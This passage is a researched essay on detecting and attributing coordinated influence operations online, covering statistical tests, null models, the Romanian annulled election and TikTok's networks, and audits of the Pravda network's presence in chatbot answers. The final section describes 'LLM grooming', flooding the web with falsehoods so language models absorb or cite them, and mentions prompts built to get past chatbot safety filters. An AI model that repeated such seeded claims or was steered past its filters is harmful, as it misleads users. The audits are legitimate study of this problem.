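Silva and colleagues say the less active pair is probably coordinated, but its p-value alone doesn't support this. In a sample of roughly 800,000 pairs that had something in common, fewer than 1% had p-values below 0.01, which is no more than random choice would produce.

The version that did best on average ranks accounts by multiplying each pair's p-values for hashtags, links and reposts, then multiplying the results across all of an account's partners. The smaller the product, the more suspicious the account. The product is not itself a p-value, because two independent p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but chance alone gives a product that small or smaller about 17% of the time. Silva and colleagues say that their combined scores are not calibrated probabilities and use them only for ranking. The ranking is still biased, because an account with more partners has more numbers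 below 1 to multiply and can look suspicious for that reason alone.

They tested the rankings on nine operations that platforms had identified, each mixed with control accounts. Their main measure was the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

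The average AUC was about 0.75, but it varied widely between operations. The ranking was nearly perfect for an operation from Venezuela (1.0) and the one from Cuba (0.97), and mediocre for one from China (0.67). Four operations from Iran had AUCs of 0.76, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.34. In the last of these, the ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation did. Reversing that ranking would have raised the AUC to 0.66, but only someone who already knew which accounts belonged to the operation could have known to reverse it.

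The failures may have several causes. The shuffling ignores topics and communities, so people who support the same cause will share far more than random choice predicts. It also ignores timing. And if an operation's own accounts produced most of a hashtag's uses, the method will treat the hashtag as popular and won't count their shared use of it as unusual.

A high AUC does not solve the problem of base rates. Silva and colleagues had to exclude accounts with too little activity to compare, which removed about half of the operations' accounts and more than 96% of the controls. As a result, about half of the accounts in the final test belonged to operations, a far larger share than there would be on a real platform.

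### How strong coordination must be before anyone can find it

A detector may fail because it is badly designed or because the data contain too little evidence for any detector to work. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) work out the point at which the evidence becomes too weak.

They look at timing. For two accounts that acted on the same item, they measure the average wait between one account's action and the other's next. They then keep the same actions but redraw their times at random, and count how often the wait is at least as short. The answer depends on what "at random" means, so they compare four null models:

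| Null model | How it redraws the time of an action | Share of cases rated easy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform by type of action | Any time during the period in which anyone did this kind of thing | 84% |
| Uniform by account | Any time during the account's own active period | 81% |
| Account activity | Same date, at an hour when the account usually posts on that weekday | 54% |
| Item virality | A time at which some account really acted on the item | 36% |

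Suppose two people in Madrid share a breaking story five minutes apart, at around nine in the evening. Under either uniform model this looks very suspicious, because the two shares could have fallen anywhere in a period of weeks or months. The account-activity model allows for both people usually being online at nine. Under the item-virality model the timing may not look suspicious at all, since most people who shared the story did so that evening.

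To define an "easy" case, Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score, −ln p − 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 3.6, and one of 0.5 gives −0.3. Pairs that behave as the null model predicts have an average score of 0. The *signal strength*, μ, is the average score of pairs within the coordinated group.

Now arrange the scores in a grid with a row and a column for every account. If the coordinated accounts were next to one another, their scores would form a visible block of higher numbers. But nobody knows which accounts they are, so the block is scattered through the grid. Statisticians had already studied how strong such a hidden block must be before a test can detect it. For k coordinated accounts among n, the main thresholds are:

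- No test is reliable below μ = √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).
- Checking every possible group of k accounts works above μ = 2√(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).
- A fast test, which measures the strongest overall pattern in the grid, works above μ = √n / (k − 1).

With 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, ln(n/k) = ln 100 = 4.61, so the thresholds are √(9.21/99) = 0.31, 2√(4.61/99) = 0.43, and 100/99 = 1.01.

Below 0.31, detection is *impossible*, meaning that every test's chances of a false alarm and of missing the group add up to at least 34%. Detection is *easy* above 1.01 and *hard* between 0.31 and 1.01. Checking every possible group would work above 0.43, but there are about 10^242 groups of 100, far too many for any computer to check. Between 0.31 and 0.43, nobody has proved whether any test works.

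In the model that Iannucci and colleagues use, a signal of 0.31 means that about 3% of coordinated pairs have a p-value below 0.01, compared with 1% of ordinary pairs. At a signal of 1.01, about 10% of coordinated pairs do. An operation can be in the easy range even though nine in ten of its pairs look unremarkable by that standard, because 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and the small differences add up. Combining the pairs might therefore reveal diffuse optimization pressure that no single account would.

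The size of the group and of the crowd around it also matter:

| Coordinated accounts | All accounts | No test is reliable below | Known fast tests need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.43 | 10.1 |

For the group of 500, adding up all the scores in the grid works better than looking for a pattern, and needs a signal of only about √2 × n/k². The weakest signal that a fast test can detect is then almost as weak as the weakest that any test could detect. An operator who wants to stay hidden does better with a small group.

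In the last row, the same 100 accounts are hidden in a crowd 100 times as large. The evidence needed in principle rises only from 0.31 to 0.43, but known fast tests need a signal ten times as strong. Narrowing the search, for example to accounts that posted about one election, can therefore help a great deal.

### Adding up several kinds of action

An operation may coordinate its links, hashtags and replies too weakly for an analyst to notice in any one of them. If the coordination is equally strong in M kinds of action, the analyst can add up each pair's scores across all M. This makes the coordinated group's average M times as high but increases random variation only by a factor of √M, so each threshold falls by a factor of √M.

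With four kinds of action instead of one, the lower threshold for detecting a group of 100 accounts among 10,000 falls from 0.31 to 0.15, and the higher threshold, which applies to fast tests, falls from 1.01 to 0.51. A fast test would therefore miss a group with a signal of 0.6 in each kind of action if it examined each kind separately, but would detect the group if it added the signals together.

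This calculation assumes that the kinds of action are independent, that the signal is equally strong in all of them, and that every pair of accounts can be compared in each. Real operations don't meet these conditions. Iannucci and colleagues examined seven kinds of action in 26 labelled operations and found that a pair typically overlapped in only one or two. Accounts in the same operation also did different things, so adding up the scores diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Pooling made more cases easy, but every operation that was easy after pooling was already easy in at least one kind of action.

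### Dense clusters almost everywhere

Using the same data, Iannucci and colleagues rate from 36% to 84% of cases as easy to detect, depending only on the null model. A case is one operation paired with either one kind of action or all seven kinds pooled. A claim that an operation is easy to detect therefore means little without a stated null model.

None of the four models is clearly right. Under the uniform models, daily habits and shared news register as synchrony, and even the control accounts look synchronised. The item-virality model has the opposite fault and can miss real coordination. In these data, many posts and links had only two accounts acting on them. If each account acted once, the model can only redraw their times from those same two moments, so the two actions can never look unusually close together. In half of all cases, this model detected no signal.

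The ratings predict which operations one can find. Iannucci and colleagues scored their fast test from 0 to 1, with a high score only if it flagged most of an operation's accounts and few others. The median score was between 0.39 and 0.48 for easy cases, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 for hard and impossible ones. However, they calculated the signal from accounts already known to belong to the operation. An investigator looking for an unknown operation can't do this, and so can't tell whether the case is easy, hard or impossible.

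Surprisingly, the crude uniform models were best at recovering the operations. This may be because these operations did not try to imitate ordinary timing, perhaps because platforms had missed the ones that did. The control accounts may also have been easier to tell apart from the operations because they were sampled at no more than 100 posts each, from the operation's dates. The studies by Pantè, Silva and Iannucci and their colleagues all use the same collection of labelled operations, so they may share such quirks.

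Iannucci and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a dense cluster, a group whose members act together far more than chance predicts, indicates coordination. They searched each case for the densest group and compared it with the densest group found after shuffling the scores. Across the four null models, 81 cases were rated impossible. The search found a significantly dense group in 77 of them, but only 19 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

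A dense cluster alone is therefore not evidence of coordination, even with a very small p-value. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all kinds of action, the groups their fast test picked out were typically 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronised as the operations themselves. Yet 78% to 96% of the accounts in a typical group were controls. Some of these controls may have been activists or fans who had organised, since the labels cover only accounts that a platform had linked to an operation. Others may simply have been reacting to the same events.

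## Attribution: from linked accounts to whoever runs them

Even when a test correctly picks out a coordinated group, it doesn't reveal who coordinated it or why. *Attribution* is the inference from observed activity to the operator who runs the accounts and the sponsor who pays for or orders the work. Operator and sponsor may be the same, but sponsors often hire companies that also work for other clients. Getting from a group of accounts to a sponsor's purpose usually takes four steps:

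| Step | Question | Useful evidence | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts to infrastructure | Do the accounts depend on the same tools? | Posting software, login records, identical text | Unrelated people use the same popular tools |
| Infrastructure to operator | Who controls the accounts through those tools? | Website registrations, phone numbers, internet addresses | Operators hide their location or imitate someone else |
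| Operator to sponsor | Who ordered or paid for the work? | Contracts, bank transfers, leaked messages | Money passes through intermediaries |
| Sponsor to purpose | What did the sponsor want? | Instructions, and how the activity changes when conditions do | One campaign can serve several aims |

Uncertainty compounds along this chain. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that some accounts share infrastructure and, if they do, 90% sure who operates it. If that identification is correct, the investigator is 60% sure of the sponsor, and if the sponsor is also correct, 70% sure of the purpose. The probability of having the right sponsor is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51%, and the probability that all four conclusions are right is about 36%. Proof that the accounts share infrastructure would raise that last figure only to about 38%.

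Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, divide the evidence into technical traces, the accounts' behaviour, and context, which includes the content of the posts and the likely motives. Very few investigators see all of it. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, but they and the platforms seldom publish the underlying data. Journalists and academics mostly work from public posts, company records and leaks.

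Several reports that name the same culprit may depend on one source. Of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated someone else's, and 10 added evidence to someone else's. Typically, a platform tells a research team about accounts it is going to remove, and the team finds public examples of their activity and publishes its report alongside the platform's announcement. If the platform has the wrong culprit, the report probably will too.

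### What posting software can reveal

Behaviour alone can be strong evidence that accounts share an operator. Before the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran some accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists and others posing as right-wing Americans. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, from the German social science institute GESIS, reports that the two groups posted 1,661 identical tweets. Real political opponents are unlikely to write the same thing so often by chance. But any operator running accounts on both sides might produce the same overlap, so the tweets are little help in identifying the agency.

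Technical traces can sometimes provide more evidence of who runs linked accounts. Twitter used to record which app had sent each post, and anyone could register an app that posted automatically from many accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined the apps behind 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Excluding the least and most widely used apps left 496, which had sent 21 million posts.

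One of their methods links two apps if mostly the same accounts used both:

overlap = accounts that used both apps / (accounts that used the less popular app + 1)

The added 1 lowers the scores of apps with very few users. Pote and colleagues kept only the pairs that scored above 0.86.

In one of the resulting clusters, 12 accounts from the Internet Research Agency used five apps, and each pair of apps shared nine accounts on average. All their posts were reposts, some from real news outlets such as *Time* and others from fake local ones. Activity from four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, with correlations of about 0.75. It seems very likely that one operator controlled all the accounts and apps.

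Another cluster shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose ten accounts use both a custom-made Turkish app and Hootsuite, a commercial tool for managing social media accounts. The overlap between the two apps is 10/11, or 0.91, so the method links them. If ten other accounts use both a Russian app and Hootsuite, the method links those two apps as well. The Turkish and Russian apps then end up in the same cluster, although no account uses both. Pote and colleagues found a cluster of this kind and recognised that only Hootsuite connected its apps.

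The largest group of similarly named apps that Pote and colleagues found is harder to interpret. It contains 48 apps whose names consist of "erased" and a number. Accounts from 12 operations used them, and one app appears in operations associated with ten countries. Pote and colleagues think separate operators probably rented the apps from one service, but they could not confirm this because the apps no longer work. The names might also be labels that Twitter gave to deleted apps, in which case they would not be evidence of a common owner. The app linked to ten countries would still suggest that operations shared a tool, but the operators who used it may know nothing about one another.

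Pote and colleagues also grouped accounts that used the same apps in the same proportions. Two of these groups came from the Internet Research Agency and posted through tools called "masss post4" and "masss post5", whose names suggest a single developer. Both groups spread a hoax about a chemical disaster. The researchers suggest that the agency split the work to avoid detection, because the two groups had no accounts in common. However, the method puts each account in only one group, so no two groups could share an account.

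The case studies also lack ordinary accounts for comparison. One group combined accounts from Turkish, Saudi, Chinese and Iranian operations, with "Twitter for Mac" given as the example app. Without knowing how many ordinary users had the same combination of apps, we can't tell how strong such a link is as evidence. In a separate test that did include ordinary accounts, adding app use to five other signals raised the median AUC modestly, from 0.56 to 0.64. Outsiders can no longer use this evidence on new operations, because X has stopped providing app names.

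### Hired sellers and the missing sponsor

Technical evidence often leads only to a company that sells fake engagement, and these companies charge so little that almost anyone could be the sponsor. In an experiment that Pamment and Smith describe, researchers at a NATO-affiliated centre bought more than 50,000 fake likes, comments and other reactions for €300, or about 0.6 cents each. They then reported the accounts to the platforms, and a month later 80% were still active.

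A seller's location is also weak evidence of where its client is. Identifying the client usually takes a payment record, a contract, or a message containing instructions. In one of Pamment and Smith's illustrative cases, an investigator traces several accounts to a website owned by a public relations company, then finds a relevant contract on the company's site. Real sponsors are rarely that careless, so leaks and court-ordered disclosures matter a great deal at this step.

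When such records are missing, people often ask who benefits. This helps to draw up a list of suspects, but the fact that a suspect benefits is weak evidence against them, because most campaigns benefit many people who had no part in them. Suppose there are ten equally plausible sponsors. The real sponsor has a 95% chance of benefiting from the campaign, and each of the others has a 50% chance. Learning that one suspect benefits gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, which raises the probability that this suspect is the sponsor from 10% to about 17%.

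Asking who benefits is even less reliable if someone may be running a *false flag*, an operation designed to look like somebody else's work. An operator might try to discredit a politician by having obviously fake accounts praise them and waiting for someone to expose the accounts, so the politician would appear to benefit from an operation meant to harm them.

Operators can fake technical and behavioural evidence too. A VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another country, can disguise an operator's location. In the operations that Pote and colleagues studied, some apps had names that imitated Twitter's own, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". Another app's name looked exactly like "Tweetbot", the name of a popular app, but used a Greek letter in place of the Latin O. These names only hid where the posts came from, but similar tricks could point investigators toward an innocent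 party.

The possibility of a false flag also weakens clues that look reliable. Suppose accounts are active during Moscow office hours. A Russian operator might work those hours 80% of the time, an ordinary operator from elsewhere 20% of the time, and one trying to frame Russia 90% of the time. The clue favours a Russian operator over an ordinary foreign one by 4 to 1, but slightly favours an impostor over a Russian operator. A bank transfer is better evidence because it is harder to fake and investigators can check it against a second bank's records.

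### What a campaign's design suggests about its sponsor

Thiele and colleagues try to learn about the unknown sponsors of manipulation campaigns from features that outsiders can observe. They reviewed 62 studies of these campaigns and picked out three features: the campaign's scale, how elaborate its content is, and how well it is disguised. Rating each as high or low gives eight types of campaign. Large scale and elaborate content suggest a sponsor with ample resources, and careful disguise suggests one with a lot to lose from exposure.

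This reasoning treats sponsors as weighing costs against benefits. For a given type of campaign, the expected benefit is

EU = p_W U_W − (1 − p_W) C_F − p_D p_P C_P − C

Here p_W is the probability that the campaign succeeds, U_W is the value of success, C_F is the cost of failure, and C is the cost of the campaign itself. The probability of detection is p_D, the probability that punishment follows detection is p_P, and the cost of that punishment, such as sanctions or lost reputation, is C_P.

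Suppose a crude campaign costs €10,000 and has a 60% chance of detection, while a well-disguised one costs €30,000 and has a 20% chance. Both are equally likely to succeed, and half of all detections lead to punishment. If punishment would cost the sponsor C_P, its expected cost is 0.3 × C_P for the crude campaign and 0.1 × C_P for the disguised one. Paying an extra €20,000 for disguise makes sense only if 0.2 × C_P exceeds €20,000, so a sponsor who pays it presumably has more than €100,000 to lose.

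*Are we being manipulated?* (2026), an article from the Weizenbaum Institute, the research institute behind the typology, gives examples. During the Syrian civil war, networks of accounts posted identical messages with little attempt to hide, which suggests that their sponsors did not fear exposure. Accounts linked to the Chinese embassy in London posed as British users to promote the ambassador, and the disguise fits a sponsor that would be embarrassed to be caught manipulating a foreign public. Only one of the eight types, a small and barely disguised campaign with elaborate content aimed at a narrow audience, has no clear documented case. Such campaigns may be rare, or investigators may be missing them.

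The typology can narrow a list of suspects but can't identify which one is responsible, because many governments and companies have similar resources and similar reasons to hide. Outsourcing weakens it further, because if a seller gives every client the same level of disguise, the disguise doesn't show how much a client has to lose. AI is also making good disguises cheaper. If the well-disguised campaign in the example cost only €1,000 more than the crude one, it would be worthwhile for anyone with more than €5,000 to lose.

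### Stating how sure one is

Attributions are often rated as low, medium or high confidence. In the case of the public relations company, Pamment and Smith give high confidence to the technical evidence, such as the ownership of the website, and medium confidence to the evidence from behaviour and content. Rating each kind of evidence separately is more informative than a single label, and rating each step of the chain would help even more. "High confidence" in an announcement may apply only to the claim that one operator ran the accounts, while readers take it to cover the government named in the next sentence.

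Vague wording causes the same problem. "Kremlin-backed" could mean that the Russian government ordered an operation, paid for it or merely approved of it. The alleged owner of the Internet Research Agency was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman reportedly close to President Vladimir Putin. The agency did not belong to the Russian state, but Pamment and Smith think it probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. Saying that the agency ran an account is therefore different from saying that the government ordered its posts.

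Politics can also affect the wording of public attributions. In April 2020, the European Union's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid disinformation after pressure from Beijing, so there may be strong evidence behind a cautious public statement. Published attributions are also a poor guide to base rates. Nearly half of the attributions in Pamment and Smith's sample named actors in Russia, but they think this partly reflects how familiar investigators are with Russian methods. An analyst who started from a 50% probability that Russia was responsible for any new operation would repeat that bias.

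The Carnegie Endowment (2022) warns that platforms may censor genuine users wrongly tied to an operation, and that governments may sanction the wrong country. Before a vote, a false accusation could itself shift the debate or damage trust in the result.

### Operations that work through sincere people

Tracing a campaign's accounts to a sponsor does not show that everyone in the campaign works for the operator. Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington who studies online rumours, found that information operations often work through people who sincerely believe what they post. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) also describes modern campaigns as participatory, meaning that they use their audience to amplify a message, so sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state.

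In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to inspire a street demonstration. Hundreds of real people had signed up in earnest, over a real grievance. Pamment and Smith point out that one could hardly say the adversary caused the issue or the demonstration.

Conversely, a genuine account can do things its owner never intended. Pote and colleagues investigated RoundYearFun, a family of web games, after finding complaints that the games posted and followed accounts without users' knowledge. When they connected a new test account to one of the games, the game used it to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four cryptocurrency posts without notifying them. If an investigator found many such accounts promoting the same coin, they would be right to suspect a common controller, but the accounts' owners would not be to blame.

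Online activity is often both operated and organic. Suppose a hashtag has 10,000 posts, of which an operator's fake accounts wrote 200 and paid influencers wrote 300. Unpaid people wrote the other 9,500, some in reply to the fake accounts. Investigators can attribute 500 posts to the operator, but the unpaid people were still expressing their own views, even if the operator steered the hashtag as a whole.

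For each group of posts, an investigator can usefully ask who wrote them, whether anyone paid for them, whether readers knew about the payment, and whether the writers knew whom they were helping. An influencer may know only the advertising agency that sent the brief, while the agency knows the client.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with almost 23% of the vote. The surprise led Romanians and others to search Google for Georgescu's name nearly two million times that night. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, reports that engagement on Telegram and TikTok spiked before Georgescu's rise.

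The Romanian authorities then released declassified intelligence documents containing allegations of cyberattacks, probably by a state, and of covert, coordinated and paid campaigns on social media. On December 6, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round. The election authority later barred Georgescu from the new election, which took place in May 2025.

The most specific allegation of common control was that a coordinated network of 25,000 TikTok accounts was supporting Georgescu. TikTok's response is public because of *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in the US Congress. The report is partisan and presents the affair as part of a European campaign to censor conservatives, but it quotes letters that TikTok sent to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In one dated December 7, TikTok wrote that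 it had neither found nor received any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign.

Ten days later, TikTok announced that it had disrupted a network of 4,453 accounts run from Turkey. By January 7, it had banned another 22,764 accounts that it considered part of the same network, for a total of 27,217. The table combines the networks that promoted particular candidates or parties, as listed in the running log of TikTok (2024), with the final follower count for the largest one, which the investigative journalism site VSquare took from TikTok's later report:

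| Run from | Accounts | Followers | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 27,217 | 70,800 | The AUR party and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu |
| Romania | 78 | 1,781 | Georgescu |
| Romania | 12 | 1,704 | Mircea Geoană, an independent |
| Romania | 21 | 123 | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberal Party |
| Moldova | 68 | 2 | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democratic Party |

The match in numbers is weak evidence that TikTok had found the 25,000 accounts, because the network from Turkey mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party with its own interests in the election. The network's accounts also posted comments, not videos. The House Judiciary Committee is wrong to use the letter of December 7 to cast doubt on the intelligence claim, because the letter shows only what TikTok knew the day after the annulment, which was evidently not everything. The committee's description of the Romanian case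 leaves out the much larger network that TikTok reported afterwards.

TikTok can see logins and devices, so its evidence linking the accounts to their operator is probably strong. It concluded that a seller of fake engagement ran the 27,217 accounts and that someone had paid the seller to post the comments. But TikTok says it doesn't know who directed the activity or where they were. The accounts were located in Turkey, but a seller there could have had a client in Romania, Russia or anywhere else.

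The accounts had about three followers each, but follower counts are a poor measure of how many people saw their comments, which appear under other people's videos. Fake engagement around one candidate doesn't distinguish that candidate from the rest, either. TikTok says it blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December, and the smaller networks supported several different politicians.

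TikTok has an interest in playing down manipulation on its platform. If it broke EU rules on protecting elections, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. According to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*, the company at first said it had found no covert operation related to the presidential election in recent weeks. It later reported it had disrupted the 78 accounts promoting Georgescu in late November. But no outsider has comparable data, and a company under investigation takes a risk if it misleads the regulator.

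Outside researchers could check only some of the evidence. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* says the group flagged 47 suspicious accounts on November 28 and 48 more on December 3. Some appeared to impersonate Georgescu and others showed signs of fake engagement. TikTok removed 41 accounts from the first batch and 42 from the second. These removals confirm that most of the accounts broke the platform's rules, but not that the same operator ran them, since fans can also set up accounts in a candidate's name.

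The clearest evidence about a sponsor was financial. On November 28, TikTok told Romania's media regulator about suspicious videos that looked like undisclosed paid promotion of Georgescu. Romania's tax authority later found that the National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign, according to a BBC report quoted by the House Judiciary Committee. The party had its own candidate, Ciucă, but the influencer campaign it paid for reportedly ended up promoting Georgescu.

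The payment is evidence linking that campaign's operator to its sponsor, but it doesn't show the sponsor's purpose. The party may have bought a message so vague that viewers connected it with the wrong candidate. Someone else may have diverted the campaign, for example by filling the comments with Georgescu's name. Or someone in the party may have wanted to help Georgescu at another rival's expense. Internal messages and the instructions given to the influencers could help distinguish these explanations. An investigator who asked only who benefited would have suspected Georgescu's own backers and probably never looked at the National Liberals.

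The House Judiciary Committee goes further and says that another Romanian party had in fact funded the alleged Russian campaign, but that does not follow from the payment. The National Liberals' money may explain the influencers' videos, but it doesn't explain who hired the seller behind the accounts in Turkey, and it has nothing to do with the alleged cyberattacks. Several sponsors with different aims may have been involved, along with many voters who liked Georgescu and posted about it for free. TikTok's findings don't identify a Russian sponsor either, and none of the networks it reported as promoting a Romanian candidate or party operated from Russia. The case for a Russian sponsor depends on intelligence that outsiders cannot fully check.

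The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok on December 17, 2024. Fortune's *EU says it has ‘serious indications’ Russia used TikTok* (2024) shows how easily the question of what TikTok did became mixed with the question of whether Russia was responsible. The investigation is about whether TikTok did enough to limit the risks to the election, so it could end in a fine without establishing who sponsored any of the accounts.

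The European Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open almost two years later. In September 2026, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). On October 8, a spokesman said the Commission was still requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

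## Whether a suspected influence produced the outcome

Even if investigators had identified every sponsor of the Romanian campaigns, they would still not know whether the campaigns changed the vote. An accusation of steering usually involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that an influence existed, that someone aimed it at the outcome, and that the outcome would have been different without it. Platform records may prove that 200 accounts posted a slogan, and a contract may prove that a client wanted it to trend, but the slogan may have been about to trend anyway.

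The *causal effect* of a suspected influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from people, places or times that the influence did not reach, and these may differ in other ways from the ones it did reach.

### How agreement passes for influence

Many measures of a campaign's influence actually measure its reach. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 49,331 chains of reposts from the 2019 British election and counted the ordinary accounts that had reposted directly from a coordinated one. They compared this count with the maximum that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in each chain, and found that the real accounts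 had limited influence. For state-run operations, they simulated how far messages would travel if every repost link were equally likely to carry them. In these simulations, several operations spread messages at least as far as the same number of centrally placed accounts.

Such figures help rule out operations that were too poorly placed to matter. But someone who reposted a message from a coordinated account might have reposted it from someone else anyway. The simulation assumes that contact spreads messages, so it can't test whether contact spread them in this case.

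People who see a campaign tend to agree with it already. Suppose a party has 1,000 supporters among 2,000 users, and 800 of the supporters and 200 of the others follow a campaign's account. Supporters have a 40% chance of posting the party's slogan and the others a 10% chance, whatever they see. Then 340 of the 1,000 followers post the slogan, compared with 160 of the 1,000 non-followers. Followers are more than twice as likely to post it, although the campaign had no effect.

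Checking the order of events doesn't help, because the followers did see the campaign before they posted. Comparing supporters who follow the account with supporters who don't would help, since 40% of each group post the slogan. But platform data rarely record how committed someone already was.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows how general this problem is. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to connect, and *contagion* is influence that passes along the connections. In the paper's opening example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him (contagion), the two may have become friends because both love thrills (homophily), or the bridge may be falling apart under them both. Holding Joey back would help to stop Ian only in the first case.

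If nobody has recorded their taste for thrills, it connects the two jumps through this path:

Joey's earlier jump ← Joey's taste for thrills → friendship ← Ian's taste for thrills → Ian's later jump

Joey and Ian became friends partly because they share tastes, so Joey's tastes help predict Ian's, while a random stranger's would not. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even without any influence, and an analyst who studies only connected accounts will find this pattern throughout the data.

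A popular argument for contagion relies on an asymmetry in one-sided friendships that can also arise without contagion. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical link in that direction looks like a sign of contagion. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no contagion. It can arise if the people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them, as popular accounts online differ from their followers.

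Researchers can separate contagion from homophily if they record either the traits behind the behaviour or the traits behind the connections. One study of an instant-messaging service matched users on 46 characteristics, but the effect of any relevant trait missing from the list could still have been mistaken for contagion. Researchers can also look for contacts who are just as similar but could not have been an influence. For a suspected campaign, these could be people who began following its accounts only after the accounts had gone silent. If they had posted the slogan as often as the earlier followers did, the campaign probably had little effect.

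The opposite mistake is also possible, since Shalizi and Thomas show that contagion can make a trait look like a cause. If a slogan happens to start among young users and then spreads between friends, it may stay more common among the young even if it has no special appeal to them. An analyst might then conclude that the slogan succeeded because it was tailored to young people.

### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

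The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish stories from Russian state media and similar sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They say the network's real audience is AI models. This tactic, known as *LLM grooming*, floods the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb them in training or find them when they search.

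The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, with 5% of answers supporting a false claim and 8% citing the network. They attribute these cases mainly to *data voids*, topics on which reliable information is scarce. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later audit for the research organisation ISD, counted citations of any source with links to the Russian state.

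| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories that the network had spread | About 450, from ten chatbots | 33% repeated the false story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions: 5 based on NewsGuard's, 3 broad, 5 very specific | 416, from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited the network |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | 300, from four chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources, with only two links to the network |

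The wording of a question alone can more than double how often state-linked sources appear in chatbots' answers. In the ISD audit, they appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to those that demanded material to support a pro-Russian conclusion. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. They say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safety filters.

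The choice of false stories probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The five questions based on NewsGuard's false stories produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had been among those 160, the rate would have been only 13%. The remaining difference could come from phrasing, from the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, from changes to the chatbots between the two audits, or from scoring.

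Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* gives NewsGuard's full breakdown: 33.55% of answers repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% were non-responses. These percentages are consistent with 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450. Excluding non-responses would have raised the headline figure to 41%. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The breakdown has a separate category for debunking, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard applied it because the company did not publish all its prompts or its coding rules.

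The lower figures have a weakness too. Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots the same 13 questions eight times each, and the chatbots mostly repeated themselves. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), breaks down the 34 answers that cited the network. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of them, citing the network in all eight answers to three questions and in four of the eight answers to a fourth. xAI's Grok-2 gave the other six, all in answer to one question. The 34 answers are therefore closer to five independent observations.

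All five of these questions were about narrow claims, and the three broad questions drew no citations. That fits the idea of data voids, but five questions picked at random from the 13 would also miss all three broad ones about 20% of the time. Two nearly identical questions provide better evidence. Copilot cited the network every time the researchers asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but never when they asked the same about Ukraine. Reputable media had widely debunked the Ukraine claim.

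### Floods that exploit gaps

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have led to citations across all kinds of questions, so citations confined to obscure topics suggest gaps in the available information instead. But a flood of false articles would also work best on obscure topics, where it has little competition, so this pattern is consistent with both explanations.

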